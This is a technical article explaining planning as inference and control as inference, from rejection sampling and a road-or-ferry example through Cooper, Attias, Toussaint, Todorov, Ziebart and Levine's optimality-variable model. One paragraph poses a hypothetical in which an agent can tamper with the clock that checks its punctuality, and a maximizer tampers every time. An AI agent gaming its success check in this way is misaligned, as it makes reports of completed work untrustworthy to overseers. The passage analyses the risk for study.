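# Probabilistic programs as task definitions and planning as inference

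## Background: conditioning on an outcome instead of maximizing a score

Planning as inference chooses actions by computing conditional probabilities. A modeller writes a program that simulates an agent and its surroundings, assumes that a desired outcome occurred, and computes which actions the agent probably took given that outcome. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act from numerical feedback, the designer usually assigns a score to each outcome, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest average score. The two methods can lead to the same action but generally do not, as a choice between two actions can show.

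### Decision problems

The standard description of a decision problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number for each pair of state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives each action a probability in every state. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence of states visited and actions taken.

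Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes the probability of a trajectory as a product:

p(trajectory) = p(s₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here s₁ is the starting state, π is the policy, and the last factor describes how the environment responds to the action. Both the agent's choices and the environment's responses can be random, but the agent controls only its choices. Much of the later trouble with planning as inference comes from methods that treat the environment's randomness as if the agent controlled it too.

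The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because trajectories are random, the usual goal is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over the trajectories the policy might produce. Brun and Sun (2026) pose the problem this way in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* and analyse it using two standard quantities. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from s if the agent takes action a there and follows its policy afterwards. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful run, with no discounting, the expected return is the probability of success.

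### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule describes how a probability changes when a new fact comes in. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the fact, the likelihood is the probability of the fact if the hypothesis holds, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis given the fact:

P(hypothesis | fact) = P(fact | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(fact)

The *Conditioning* chapter of the online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* illustrates the rule with a medical test. One percent of women at a routine screening have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80% of women with the disease and 9.6% of women without it. For a woman with a positive result, the posterior probability of cancer is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095), or about 8%. Many people without statistical training put it between 70% and 90%, which is close to the 80% likelihood and leaves out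 the 1% prior. The prior matters just as much when the hypotheses are actions, as the traveller's case below shows.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, is from another, p. It is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over values x drawn from q. It is zero only when q and p are the same, and swapping them generally changes its value.

### Probabilistic programs

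*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) defines a probabilistic program as an ordinary program that can also draw values at random and condition on facts about its own run. Random draws alone give a probability distribution over results, which anyone can estimate by running the program many times and counting how often each result appears. Conditioning changes that distribution by keeping only the runs in which a stated fact holds.

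The simplest way to carry this out is rejection sampling. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) explains it with a program that throws two dice and requires their sum to be 8. The computer runs the program and, if the sum isn't 8, discards the run and starts again. Five of the 36 equally likely throws pass, so it takes about seven attempts on average to get one usable run. In the usable runs, the first die is equally likely to show 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. It never shows 1, because the second die would then have to show 7.

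Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, write this procedure as a two-line function and use it to define conditioning. The function draws a sample, returns it if it passes the test, and otherwise calls itself again. This definition agrees with the textbook formula, in which the probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. When the test is B, the share of kept runs in which A holds is the number of runs with both A and B divided by the number with B, and this ratio approaches the formula's value as the number of runs grows.

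Rejection sampling is easy to understand but often impractically slow. If one run in a million meets the condition, each usable sample takes about a million runs. Other algorithms are designed to sample from the same conditional distribution with fewer wasted runs. Metropolis–Hastings, for example, moves from one acceptable run to another by changing a few random choices at a time, following rules that make it visit each run in proportion to its conditional probability. The program and its condition determine the distribution, so the choice of algorithm affects only how quickly and accurately a computer can sample from it.

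The condition can be an observation or a desired outcome. Van de Meent and colleagues describe a program that generates Captchas, the distorted strings that websites use to keep out bots. Conditioning it on a particular image gives a distribution over the strings that might have produced the image. If noise hides a letter, the probability spreads over the possible readings. They also describe a program that grows random trees for computer graphics, in which a film director stipulates that the tree must not touch a wall. This condition is something the director wants, but conditioning works exactly the same way as it does for an observation. Planning as inference applies the same step to actions. The program contains a prior over what the agent does and a simulator of the world, and it is conditioned on the desired outcome.

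Probabilistic Models of Cognition implements this in a short function named chooseAction, which draws an action from a prior, passes it to a simulator, conditions on the resulting state meeting the goal, and returns the action. In the book's example, Sally wants a cookie from a vending machine. Button a gives a bagel and button b gives a cookie, and the prior makes both buttons equally likely. With a reliable machine, Sally presses b in every run that ends in a cookie. The book then changes the machine so that each button delivers the wrong food one time in ten. Now Sally pressed a in a tenth of the cookie runs, so an agent that samples its action from the posterior presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The book calls this way of choosing "not optimal" but "soft-max optimal", which means that better actions get more probability but not all of it.

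Conditions need not be all-or-nothing. The *Conditioning* page of the manual for WebPPL, the language these examples run in, describes an operator that adds a number to a run's log-probability. A program can use this operator to include a graded reward.

### The road and the ferry

A traveller has to reach a town by a fixed hour and can go by road or by ferry. The road gets travellers there on time with probability 0.9 and the ferry with probability 0.5. Before any thought of success, the traveller is equally likely to pick either. As a probabilistic program:

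```
route   = "road" or "ferry", each with probability 0.5
chance  = 0.9 if route is "road", otherwise 0.5
on_time = true with probability chance
condition(on_time)
return route
```

In a thousand runs that matched the probabilities exactly, the traveller would take the road 500 times and arrive on time in 450 of those runs. The traveller would take the ferry in the other 500 and arrive on time in 250. Rejection sampling discards the 300 late runs and keeps 700, of which 450 went by road, so the posterior probability of the road is 450/700, or about 0.64. Bayes' rule gives the same figure without simulation. The priors are equal and cancel, which leaves 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.9/1.4.

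Suppose the traveller acts on this posterior, taking the road with probability 0.643 and the ferry with probability 0.357. The probability of arriving on time is then 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5, or about 76%. This is higher than the 70% from picking at random, but well below the 90% from always taking the road. All 700 kept runs arrived on time because the program kept only runs that did, including some in which the ferry happened to be on time. A new traveller who chooses between the routes with the same probabilities will sometimes be late.

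| How the traveller chooses | Probability of road | Probability of arriving on time | KL divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prior | 0.50 | 70% | 0 |
| From the posterior given success | 0.64 | 76% | 0.04 |
| By maximizing | 1.00 | 90% | 0.69 |

The last two rows differ because the posterior gives the probability that each action was taken, given success, while a maximizer picks the action that makes success most probable. The maximizer gives the ferry no weight because another action is more likely to succeed, but the ferry has some weight in the posterior because many people who arrive on time came by ferry.

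A single round of conditioning helps more when the choice of action has a stronger effect on the outcome. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that, for a one-step choice like the traveller's, the relative gain exactly equals the variance of the success rates across actions, weighted by the prior, divided by the square of their mean. The traveller's two success rates lie 0.2 either side of a mean of 0.7, so the relative gain is (0.2/0.7)², or about 8%. This raises the success rate from 70% to roughly 76%, which closes about 29% of the gap to always choosing the better action. The gain is much smaller in Russo's own example, where two slot-machine arms pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Conditioning on a payout raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to always pulling the better arm.

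The result also depends on the traveller's starting habits. If a traveller picks the road only one time in ten, the road's share of the on-time runs is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.45), or one in six, so conditioning on success still leaves this traveller on the ferry five times out of six. If the prior probability of the road is zero, it stays zero after conditioning. The maximizer's answer is the same in both cases, provided the road is open to the traveller. One remedy is to use the posterior as the next prior and condition again. Brun and Sun prove that, for a broad class of problems, repeating this step leads in the limit to the best behaviour available among the actions that the initial policy supports.

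### Three questions

The objective that conditioning optimizes differs from the probability of success and depends on the version. Levine shows that when the environment has no randomness of its own, conditioning on exponentiated reward amounts to maximizing expected reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random. Russo shows that conditioning on plain success maximizes a local estimate of the improvement, subject to a limit on how far the policy may move from where it started. Researchers also use the name "planning as inference" for several computations, such as finding the probability of each action given success, as in the traveller's case, or finding the single most probable complete run. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares these variants and concludes that the earlier ones are adequate only where the environment has little randomness.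 The traveller's environment has more randomness than that, because the ferry is late half the time.

A maximizer does better at the stated task, but conditioning may have other advantages. Levine argues that it lets a planner use the many approximate inference algorithms that statisticians have already built, and reason about combinations of tasks and about states that the agent sees only in part. Van de Meent and colleagues add that engineers and scientists have already written detailed simulators for many systems, which conditioning could put to new use. These arguments give reasons to expect a benefit but do not yet measure it.

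Conditioning can limit how often an agent exploits a flawed objective, but the limit depends on the prior. The condition in a program is a test that somebody wrote, and it can be flawed. Suppose the traveller's program checks punctuality by reading the clock at the destination, and a third action, tampering with the clock, always passes. Give tampering a prior probability of 1% and divide the rest equally between road and ferry. A maximizer tampers every time, whereas a traveller who samples from the posterior tampers about 1.4% of the time. This restraint comes entirely from the low prior on tampering, and each further round of conditioning weakens it. Russo points to a related danger in the common practice of counting a run as a success when its return exceeds some threshold. The substitute test can make the policy improve faster while pulling it away from the true objective. It is unclear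 whether a prior can still restrain an agent when the program's author did not anticipate the flaw.

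## How reward came to be written as a probability, from belief networks to 2018

The traveller's task was easy to turn into a condition because a traveller either arrives on time or doesn't. Most decision problems have graded rewards, and a program can't observe a reward of 4 the way it observes an arrival. Between the late 1980s and 2018, researchers found several ways to turn rewards into probabilities. Some of these methods change the objective from expected reward to something else, though the change is easy to miss.

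### Decisions in belief networks

A belief network is a diagram of chance variables whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. An influence diagram adds nodes for decisions and a node for the value of the result. Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, showed how to solve an influence diagram with any algorithm written for belief networks. He turns each decision into a chance variable with an arbitrary prior. He then turns the value node into a yes/no variable V, whose probability of "yes" is the value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

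P(V = yes | outcome) = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

In Cooper's example, a hidden condition is present with probability 0.4. Action 1 is worth 4 if the condition is present and −1 if it is absent, while action 2 is worth −3 if it is present and 7 if it is absent. Adding 3 to each value and dividing by 10 turns them into probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. A positive finding raises the probability of the condition to 0.62. The probability that V is "yes" is then 0.51 under action 1 and 0.38 under action 2. Reversing the rescaling gives the expected value of action 1, 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1. Because the rescaling is linear, the action most likely to produce a "yes" always has the highest expected value.

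Cooper's method is still maximization. It uses an inference algorithm to try each action in turn and picks the best, so the prior on the decision never affects the answer. An agent that instead started from equal priors, conditioned on V = yes, and sampled its action would choose action 1 only 57% of the time.

When there are several decisions, Cooper's procedure alternates between maximizing over a decision and averaging over what the decision maker learns next, which amounts to building the whole decision tree. That tree grows quickly. Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, later described a simple way to add decisions to any probabilistic inference system. Cooper's yes/no variable has outlasted his procedure, and *An inference perspective on model-based reinforcement learning* cites him for the binary variables used in control as inference.

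### Conditioning on a goal state

Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, computed a posterior over the actions themselves. His model treats actions as hidden variables with their own priors, and it conditions on reaching a goal state within a set number of steps. With the goal placed at step T, the calculation is:

P(a₀, …, a_{T−1} | s₀ = start, s_T = goal)

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) credits Attias with introducing planning as inference. *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments* (Verma and Rao, 2005) also infers actions from a start and a goal, and uses the same framework to imitate another agent's goals.

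Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, found two faults in Attias's method. The designer must fix the number of steps in advance, and the plan it proposes, the most probable action sequence, doesn't maximize expected reward, partly because a fixed sequence can't react to events. If a robot's wheels slip on its first move, the remaining moves start from the wrong place, whereas a policy would choose the next move based on where the robot ended up. A single goal state also can't represent outcomes that are merely good or slightly bad.

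### Discounted return as a probability of success

An obvious repair changes the objective. It rescales the rewards as Cooper did, gives every step its own success variable, and conditions on success at every step. The probability that every step succeeds is a product, whereas the return is a sum. Rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same sum as rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, but the products are 0.25 and 0.09.

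Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, discuss this mismatch and mention that exponentiated rewards could remove it, since multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. They chose another solution, which Toussaint and Storkey had introduced earlier that year. It draws a random stopping time and tests for success only then:

```
T       = 0, 1, 2, ... with probability (1 − γ) × γ^T
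run the policy in the environment up to step T
success = true with probability equal to the rescaled reward at step T
condition(success)
```

Here γ is the discount factor. Averaging over the stopping time gives the probability of success under a policy π:

P(success; π) = Σ_T (1 − γ) γ^T E[r_T] = (1 − γ) × V(start)

The policy that makes success most probable is therefore the one with the highest expected discounted return. Suppose γ is 0.9, one policy earns 0.5 immediately and nothing afterwards, and another earns only a reward of 1 at step 5. Their discounted returns are 0.50 and 0.59, and their success probabilities are a tenth as large, 0.050 and 0.059.

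Toussaint and colleagues compare the stopping time to the lifespan of an agent that has a probability of 1 − γ of dying after each step and receives a single reward at death. The model ignores any correlation between rewards at different times, but this does not affect the expected return, which depends only on the average reward at each step.

This construction needs no exponential or temperature, and it keeps the ordinary objective even in a random environment. But as in the traveller's case, a single round of conditioning gives each action a probability proportional to π(a | s) × Q(s, a), rather than finding the policy that makes success most probable. Toussaint and Storkey repeat the step with expectation-maximization, a general method for fitting models with hidden variables. Dayan and Hinton had linked this method to reinforcement learning in 1997.

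With exact calculations and an update that always picks the best action, their algorithm makes the same changes as policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The practical benefit has to come from inference techniques that policy iteration lacks. Toussaint and Storkey tried two:

- In a maze of 100 by 100 cells, where moves went astray with probability 0.2, their planner skipped cells that couldn't lie on a route from start to goal. It needed far fewer evaluations of the environment model than two standard algorithms. They caution against making too much of this, because similar shortcuts could speed up the standard algorithms.
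- In a continuous problem resembling golf, where harder hits were less accurate, they approximated the agent's position with bell curves. The resulting policy hit hard at first and then made smaller, more precise shots near the target.

Both experiments assumed that the planner already knew the environment's transition and reward probabilities.

### Linearly solvable control

Exponentiated reward also arose in control theory, where it simplifies the equations. Bert Kappen, in 2005, and Emanuel Todorov, from 2006, studied problems in which the controller pays for changing how a system would move by itself. Let p(s′ | s) be the passive dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state when nobody steers. In Todorov's version, the controller chooses a new distribution u(s′ | s) over next states and pays the KL divergence of u from p. The Bellman equation, which expresses a state's value through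 the values of the states that may follow it, is then:

V(s) = r(s) + max over u of { Σ u(s′ | s) V(s′) − KL(u ‖ p) }

The best u is proportional to p(s′ | s) × exp(V(s′)), and the maximum equals log Σ p(s′ | s) exp(V(s′)). Substituting this and writing z(s) for exp(V(s)) gives:

z(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′)

The maximization has disappeared and the equation is linear in z, so a computer can solve it with ordinary linear algebra. Linearity also makes it possible to build solutions to some new tasks by adding up old ones. The best dynamics follow directly from z:

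u*(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) z(s′) / Σ p(s″ | s) z(s″)

These formulas describe conditioning on survival. If every reward is zero or negative, exp(r(s)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability of surviving a visit to s. Then z(s) is the probability that a system drifting passively from s survives to the end, and u* describes how the systems that survive move.

In a hypothetical example, 600 boats drift towards a rock, and half pass on each side. Every boat on the right survives, as does one in three on the left. That leaves 300 survivors from the right and 100 from the left, so three quarters of the survivors went right. The best controller under Todorov's rules also sends a boat right with probability 3/4. Its expected reward minus the KL penalty is −0.41, compared with −0.55 for drifting and −0.69 for always going right.

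The method assumes that the controller can directly set the probabilities of next states. This assumption fails for a boat whose rudder jams one time in ten, because no steering command makes jams rarer. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) point out in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* that in general no policy produces the transitions in the formula, and that Todorov acknowledged this limit for problems with discrete states.

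The continuous version replaces direct control of probabilities with two other requirements. The controls must act through the same channels as the noise, and the penalty on control must be smaller in directions where the noise is greater. Rawlik and colleagues show that these requirements aren't enough when time advances in discrete steps. In a simple one-step problem, the controller can change the mean of the next state but not its variance, while the formula may require a different variance. In a 2012 paper, Kappen, Gómez and Opper explicitly wrote Kappen and Todorov's class of problems as inference in a graphical model. This made more inference algorithms available but kept the assumption about control.

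### Maximum entropy from demonstrations

Brian Ziebart and colleagues arrived at exponentiated reward in 2008 while working on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from examples of behaviour. Suppose the examples are drivers' routes, described by features such as distance and number of turns. Many distributions over routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes. Ziebart's method picks the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In an environment without randomness, the solution is:

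p(trajectory) ∝ exp(θ · features(trajectory))

The weights θ define the learned reward. Routes with equal reward are equally probable, and each unit of lost reward divides a route's probability by about 2.7. This exponential form follows from matching the averages while keeping the distribution as spread out as possible, so Ziebart didn't have to assume it.

Random environments cause a difficulty. If the calculation may choose any distribution over whole trajectories, early actions can depend on later chance events, as if a driver knew at noon which roads would be blocked at three. Ziebart's 2010 thesis solves this with causal entropy, which measures the randomness of each action given only what has happened so far:

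Causal entropy = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

In this formula, H is entropy. Maximizing causal entropy under the same kind of matching requirement gives a policy with a recursive form:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The last line takes an ordinary average over next states, so the agent controls its actions but not the environment's randomness. When used for control, this policy maximizes expected reward plus an entropy bonus. That objective suits a model of imperfect human drivers, but an engineer who wants the highest expected reward has to reduce the bonus.

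### One success variable per step

In 2009, Toussaint applied the exponential to success variables at every step, the option that he and his colleagues had set aside three years earlier. His method for planning robot movements defines success at each step by:

P(success at t | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(−η × cost(sₜ, aₜ))

The positive constant η controls how strongly cost affects the probability. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory adds the costs in the exponent, so a product of probabilities corresponds to a sum of costs. Equating cost with negative log-probability was already common, and *A Bayesian view on motor control and planning* describes it as typical in work that connects optimization with inference. The method worked well for planning trajectories, but its relation to minimizing expected cost remained unclear.

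Rawlik and colleagues worked out that relation in 2012. They compare the trajectories produced by a policy π with those produced by a prior policy π₀, after weighting the latter by the probability of success at every step. Both distributions contain the environment's transition probabilities, which cancel in the KL divergence and leave:

KL = E_π Σₜ [log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log π₀(aₜ | sₜ) + η × cost(sₜ, aₜ)]

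If the policy must choose one action in each state, the first term is zero. If the prior is also uniform, the second term is constant, so minimizing the divergence means minimizing expected cost. Finding that minimum is as hard as solving the original problem. Allowing random policies makes each step much easier, although one step no longer gives the best policy.

Rawlik and colleagues therefore use each solution as the next prior and repeat. They prove that the expected cost never rises and converges to the lowest possible value, provided the first policy gives every action some probability. Repeating plain Bayesian conditioning has a different limit, the policy that minimizes:

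−(1/η) log E[exp(−η × cost)]

This objective gives extra weight to runs that happen to have low cost, so it favours risky policies. It approaches ordinary expected cost as η approaches zero. The same success variable can therefore lead to different policies, depending on whether the calculation holds the environment's probabilities fixed or lets conditioning on success change them.

### Deep reinforcement learning and Levine's synthesis

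Soft Q-learning, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2017, brought maximum-entropy policies to neural networks. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will take the best action next. The soft version replaces that maximum with a smooth one:

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

For two actions with values of 1 and 0, the soft value is 1.31 when the temperature α is 1 and almost exactly 1 when α is 0.1. Soft actor-critic, which followed in 2018, trains a separate policy alongside the value estimates. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) derives both algorithms from control as inference and recovers standard Q-learning as the temperature falls to zero.

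They also place two older planning methods in the same framework. The cross-entropy method gives a trajectory a success probability of 1 if its return exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, while model-predictive path-integral control makes the probability proportional to exp(return).

According to Millidge and colleagues, algorithms derived from control as inference often outperform versions without randomness. They credit the entropy bonus with improving stability and robustness. These results are better evidence for the bonus than for treating reward as a probability, since an engineer can add the bonus to an ordinary objective without introducing a success variable.

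Levine brought much of this work together in his 2018 tutorial by setting the probability of the optimality variable to exp(r(s, a)). When reward depends only on the state, his backward calculation gives Todorov's equation for z, where the passive dynamics come from the action prior. He presents the tutorial as a unified treatment of existing ideas and lists Todorov, Ziebart, Kappen and Toussaint among his predecessors.

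Levine describes their methods as sharing a basic framework and objective. This is accurate when the results of actions are deterministic, but it overstates the similarity when they are random. In the random case, Todorov's controller can change outcome probabilities that an ordinary agent can't, and repeated conditioning in Toussaint's 2009 model favours gambles that Ziebart's causal policy doesn't. The random-horizon construction from 2006 differs from all of them because its success probability rises linearly with reward and its objective is ordinary expected return, with no entropy bonus.

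## The optimality-variable model and exponentiated reward

Levine's construction turns a graded reward into something a program can condition on. It gives each time step t an extra yes/no variable Oₜ, the optimality variable, whose probability of being 1 ("yes") rises exponentially with reward:

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ) / α)

The temperature α is a positive number that sets how steeply the probability falls as reward falls. Nobody ever observes an optimality variable. The modeller invents it, assumes that it came out "yes" at every step, and computes which actions this assumption makes probable:

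```
for each step t:
    action  = draw from the action prior
    optimal = true with probability exp(reward / α)
    condition(optimal)
    state   = the state that the action leads to
```

The derivation is simplest when each action has only one possible result. If results are random, conditioning on success also makes favorable results seem more likely than they are, so the derivation needs a correction.

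### The distribution over trajectories

With deterministic results, the prior probability of a possible trajectory is the product of the prior probabilities of its actions. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability that every optimality variable is "yes". The exponents add up, so the posterior depends on total reward:

P(trajectory | every Oₜ = 1) ∝ ∏ₜ p(aₜ | sₜ) × exp(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) / α)

Russo calls this exponential tilting. Unlike conditioning on plain success, it keeps all the possible trajectories and makes the bad ones rarer.

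Suppose a walker first chooses a west or an east gate, then one of two paths behind it. The gates carry no reward, every choice has equal prior probability, and α is 1.

| Trajectory | Total reward | Weight, exp(reward) | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| West gate, good path | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| West gate, bad path | −4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| East gate, first path | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| East gate, second path | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

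The most probable trajectory also has the highest reward. Levine points out that, in a deterministic environment, searching for this trajectory is ordinary planning. But the two eastern trajectories have a combined probability of 0.54, so a walker who samples from the posterior goes east slightly more often than west, even though the highest-reward trajectory starts at the west gate.

### Keeping the probability below one

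The formula gives a valid probability only if no reward is positive. When α is 1, for example, a reward of 2 would give the optimality variable a "probability" of about 7.4. If rewards have an upper limit, Levine fixes this by subtracting the maximum reward from the reward at every step. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation--Maximization* (2026) similarly subtracts the lowest achievable cost from the cost of each whole plan, so that the best plan has a probability of 1.

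If every run lasts T steps, subtracting c from each reward multiplies every trajectory's weight by exp(−cT/α). Because this factor is the same for every trajectory, it cancels when the probabilities are normalized, leaving the posterior unchanged. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) notes the same effect within the calculation, where the subtraction shifts all the values at a given step equally. The subtraction can still affect computing time. In a ten-step task with α at 1, subtracting 1 more than necessary from each reward makes rejection sampling discard about 22,000 times as many runs for each one it keeps.

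The subtraction can change which run is preferred when runs differ in length. Suppose an agent chooses once, with equal prior probabilities, between a two-step run that earns 1 per step and a five-step run that earns 0.5 per step. The totals are 2 and 2.5, so at a temperature of 1 the longer run has a posterior probability of 62%. Subtracting the maximum reward of 1 from every step changes the totals to 0 and −2.5, and the longer run's probability drops to 8%. An agent that maximizes total reward would also switch to the shorter run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) says that shifting any bounded reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but this is guaranteed only if the runs have equal length.

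The modeller can fix this by padding the shorter run with three empty steps and applying the subtraction to those too. The totals become −3 and −2.5, which restores the original difference. Levine also describes avoiding the subtraction by treating exp(r/α) as a non-negative weight on each state and action instead of a probability, with the rest of the calculation unchanged. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, likewise describes values above one as harmless for inference. However, the modeller can no longer interpret the model literally as a test that each step passes or fails.

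### Backward messages and soft values

Listing every trajectory quickly becomes impossible. With two actions and 50 steps there are more than a million billion of them. Levine avoids the list by working backwards from the last step with two quantities called backward messages. The first, βₜ(s, a), is the probability that every optimality variable from step t onwards is "yes" if the agent takes action a in state s. The second, βₜ(s), is the same probability before the agent has picked an action. Writing s′ for the state that follows:

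βₜ(s, a) = exp(r(s, a) / α) × βₜ₊₁(s′)

βₜ(s) = Σₐ p(a | s) × βₜ(s, a)

At the last step there is no later message, so βₜ(s, a) is just exp(r(s, a)/α). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action:

π(a | s) = p(a | s) × βₜ(s, a) / βₜ(s)

Earlier optimality variables don't appear because they carry no further information about the current action once the current state is known. For the walker, the message at the west gate is the average of 1.00 and 0.02, or 0.51, and the message at the east gate is 0.61. The probability of going east is 0.61/(0.51 + 0.61), or 0.54, which agrees with the full list.

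Taking logarithms turns the messages into values on the same scale as reward. Let Q(s, a) be α log βₜ(s, a) and V(s) be α log βₜ(s). The three equations become:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σₐ p(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / α)

π(a | s) = p(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

The first line is the standard recursion for the value of an action. The second is the smooth maximum from soft Q-learning, weighted by the action prior. With this weighting, it lies between the average value under the prior and the value of the best action, and it approaches the average as α grows.

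When the prior is uniform, Levine drops the constant p(a | s). The value function is then the soft Q-learning formula, V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) / α), and the policy simplifies to exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α).

Leaving out the prior adds α log n to the value of each step, where n is the number of available actions. This term, too, cancels only if every state offers the same number of actions and every run has the same length. Otherwise, the formulas without the prior favour longer runs and states with more actions.

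### What the posterior maximizes

A policy can be judged by how close its trajectories come to the posterior. In a deterministic environment, the KL divergence between the two leads to this identity for any policy π:

E[total reward] − α × E[Σₜ KL(π ‖ p)] = V(s₁) − α × KL(trajectories under π ‖ posterior)

The left side is the policy's expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the action prior, summed over the states it visits. On the right, V(s₁) doesn't depend on the policy, and the final divergence is zero only when the policy matches the posterior exactly. The posterior policy therefore maximizes the left side, and the maximum is V(s₁).

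If the prior is uniform over n actions, the KL divergence at each step is log n minus the policy's entropy. Up to a constant, the objective is then expected reward plus α times entropy, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

The walker prefers the east gate because of this penalty. Behind the west gate, the posterior takes the good path 98% of the time. The expected reward there is −0.07, but the penalty for departing so far from even odds is 0.60, for a total of −0.67. Behind the east gate both paths are equally good, so the walker can keep to even odds and avoid the penalty, for a total of −0.5. The penalty applies in situations that require a precise choice, even when the right choice is obvious.

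A non-uniform prior works like a change in reward. Levine notes that a modeller can move it into the reward function, which means adding α log p(a | s) to the reward. For example, lowering an action's prior probability from 10% to 1% has the same effect on its odds relative to the other actions as cutting its reward by 2.3α. A low prior therefore acts as a fixed penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh.

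Control engineers often choose the prior for practical reasons. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, compares it to the initial guess in an optimization. A controller that replans at every moment can use its previous plan as the prior, and an engineer can use the prior to encode an existing policy or the limits of a motor. Honda also notes that a similar product of a prior and an exponential appears in direct preference optimization, a method for aligning large language models.

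### Temperature and the scale of reward

Doubling every reward doesn't change a maximizer's choice, but it does change the choice probabilities of an agent that samples from the posterior, because it has the same effect as halving the temperature. Suppose a traveller can choose among three routes. The road always gets them there on time, the ferry one hour late and the footpath three hours late. The reward is minus the delay in hours.

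| Prior on road, ferry, footpath | Temperature | Road | Ferry | Footpath | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 71% | 26% | 4% | 22 minutes |
| Equal | 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 8 minutes |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 1 | 25% | 74% | 1% | 46 minutes |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.5 | 48% | 52% | 0.1% | 31 minutes |
| Any that allows the road | Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | None |

Recording the delay in half-hours instead of hours, while leaving α at 1, would double the rewards and move the traveller from the first row to the second. The average delay would fall by almost two thirds, even though the routes and the traveller's preferences would be the same. In control as inference, the designer's choice of unit for rewards is therefore part of the task definition. A separate temperature makes this choice visible, although Levine remarks that it adds no generality, since a designer can always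 multiply 1/α into the reward.

The equal prior isn't neutral either. If a second, identical ferry opens and all four options get equal prior probability, the probability of taking a ferry at a temperature of 1 rises from 26% to 41%, even though the traveller has gained nothing of value. Splitting the original ferry's prior between the two boats avoids the problem, provided the modeller recognizes that they are duplicates.

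Rawat warns that the objective gives catastrophic actions some probability, which matters in safety-critical settings. That probability depends on the temperature. If an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and a disastrous one with reward −10, with equal priors and a temperature of 1, it picks the disastrous action about once in 22,000 choices. Over 10,000 choices, it has a 36% chance of doing so at least once. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance over 10,000 choices falls to about one in 50,000. A designer who chooses the temperature to encourage exploration therefore also affects how often such accidents happen.

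### Why an exponential?

Levine concedes that the exponential may at first seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" and defends it by the posterior it produces. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, calls it a mathematical trick that makes reward equal to the log-likelihood of optimality. Rawat describes it as a modelling assumption chosen so that the posterior matches maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. On these accounts, this match is not evidence for the exponential, because researchers chose the exponential to produce it.

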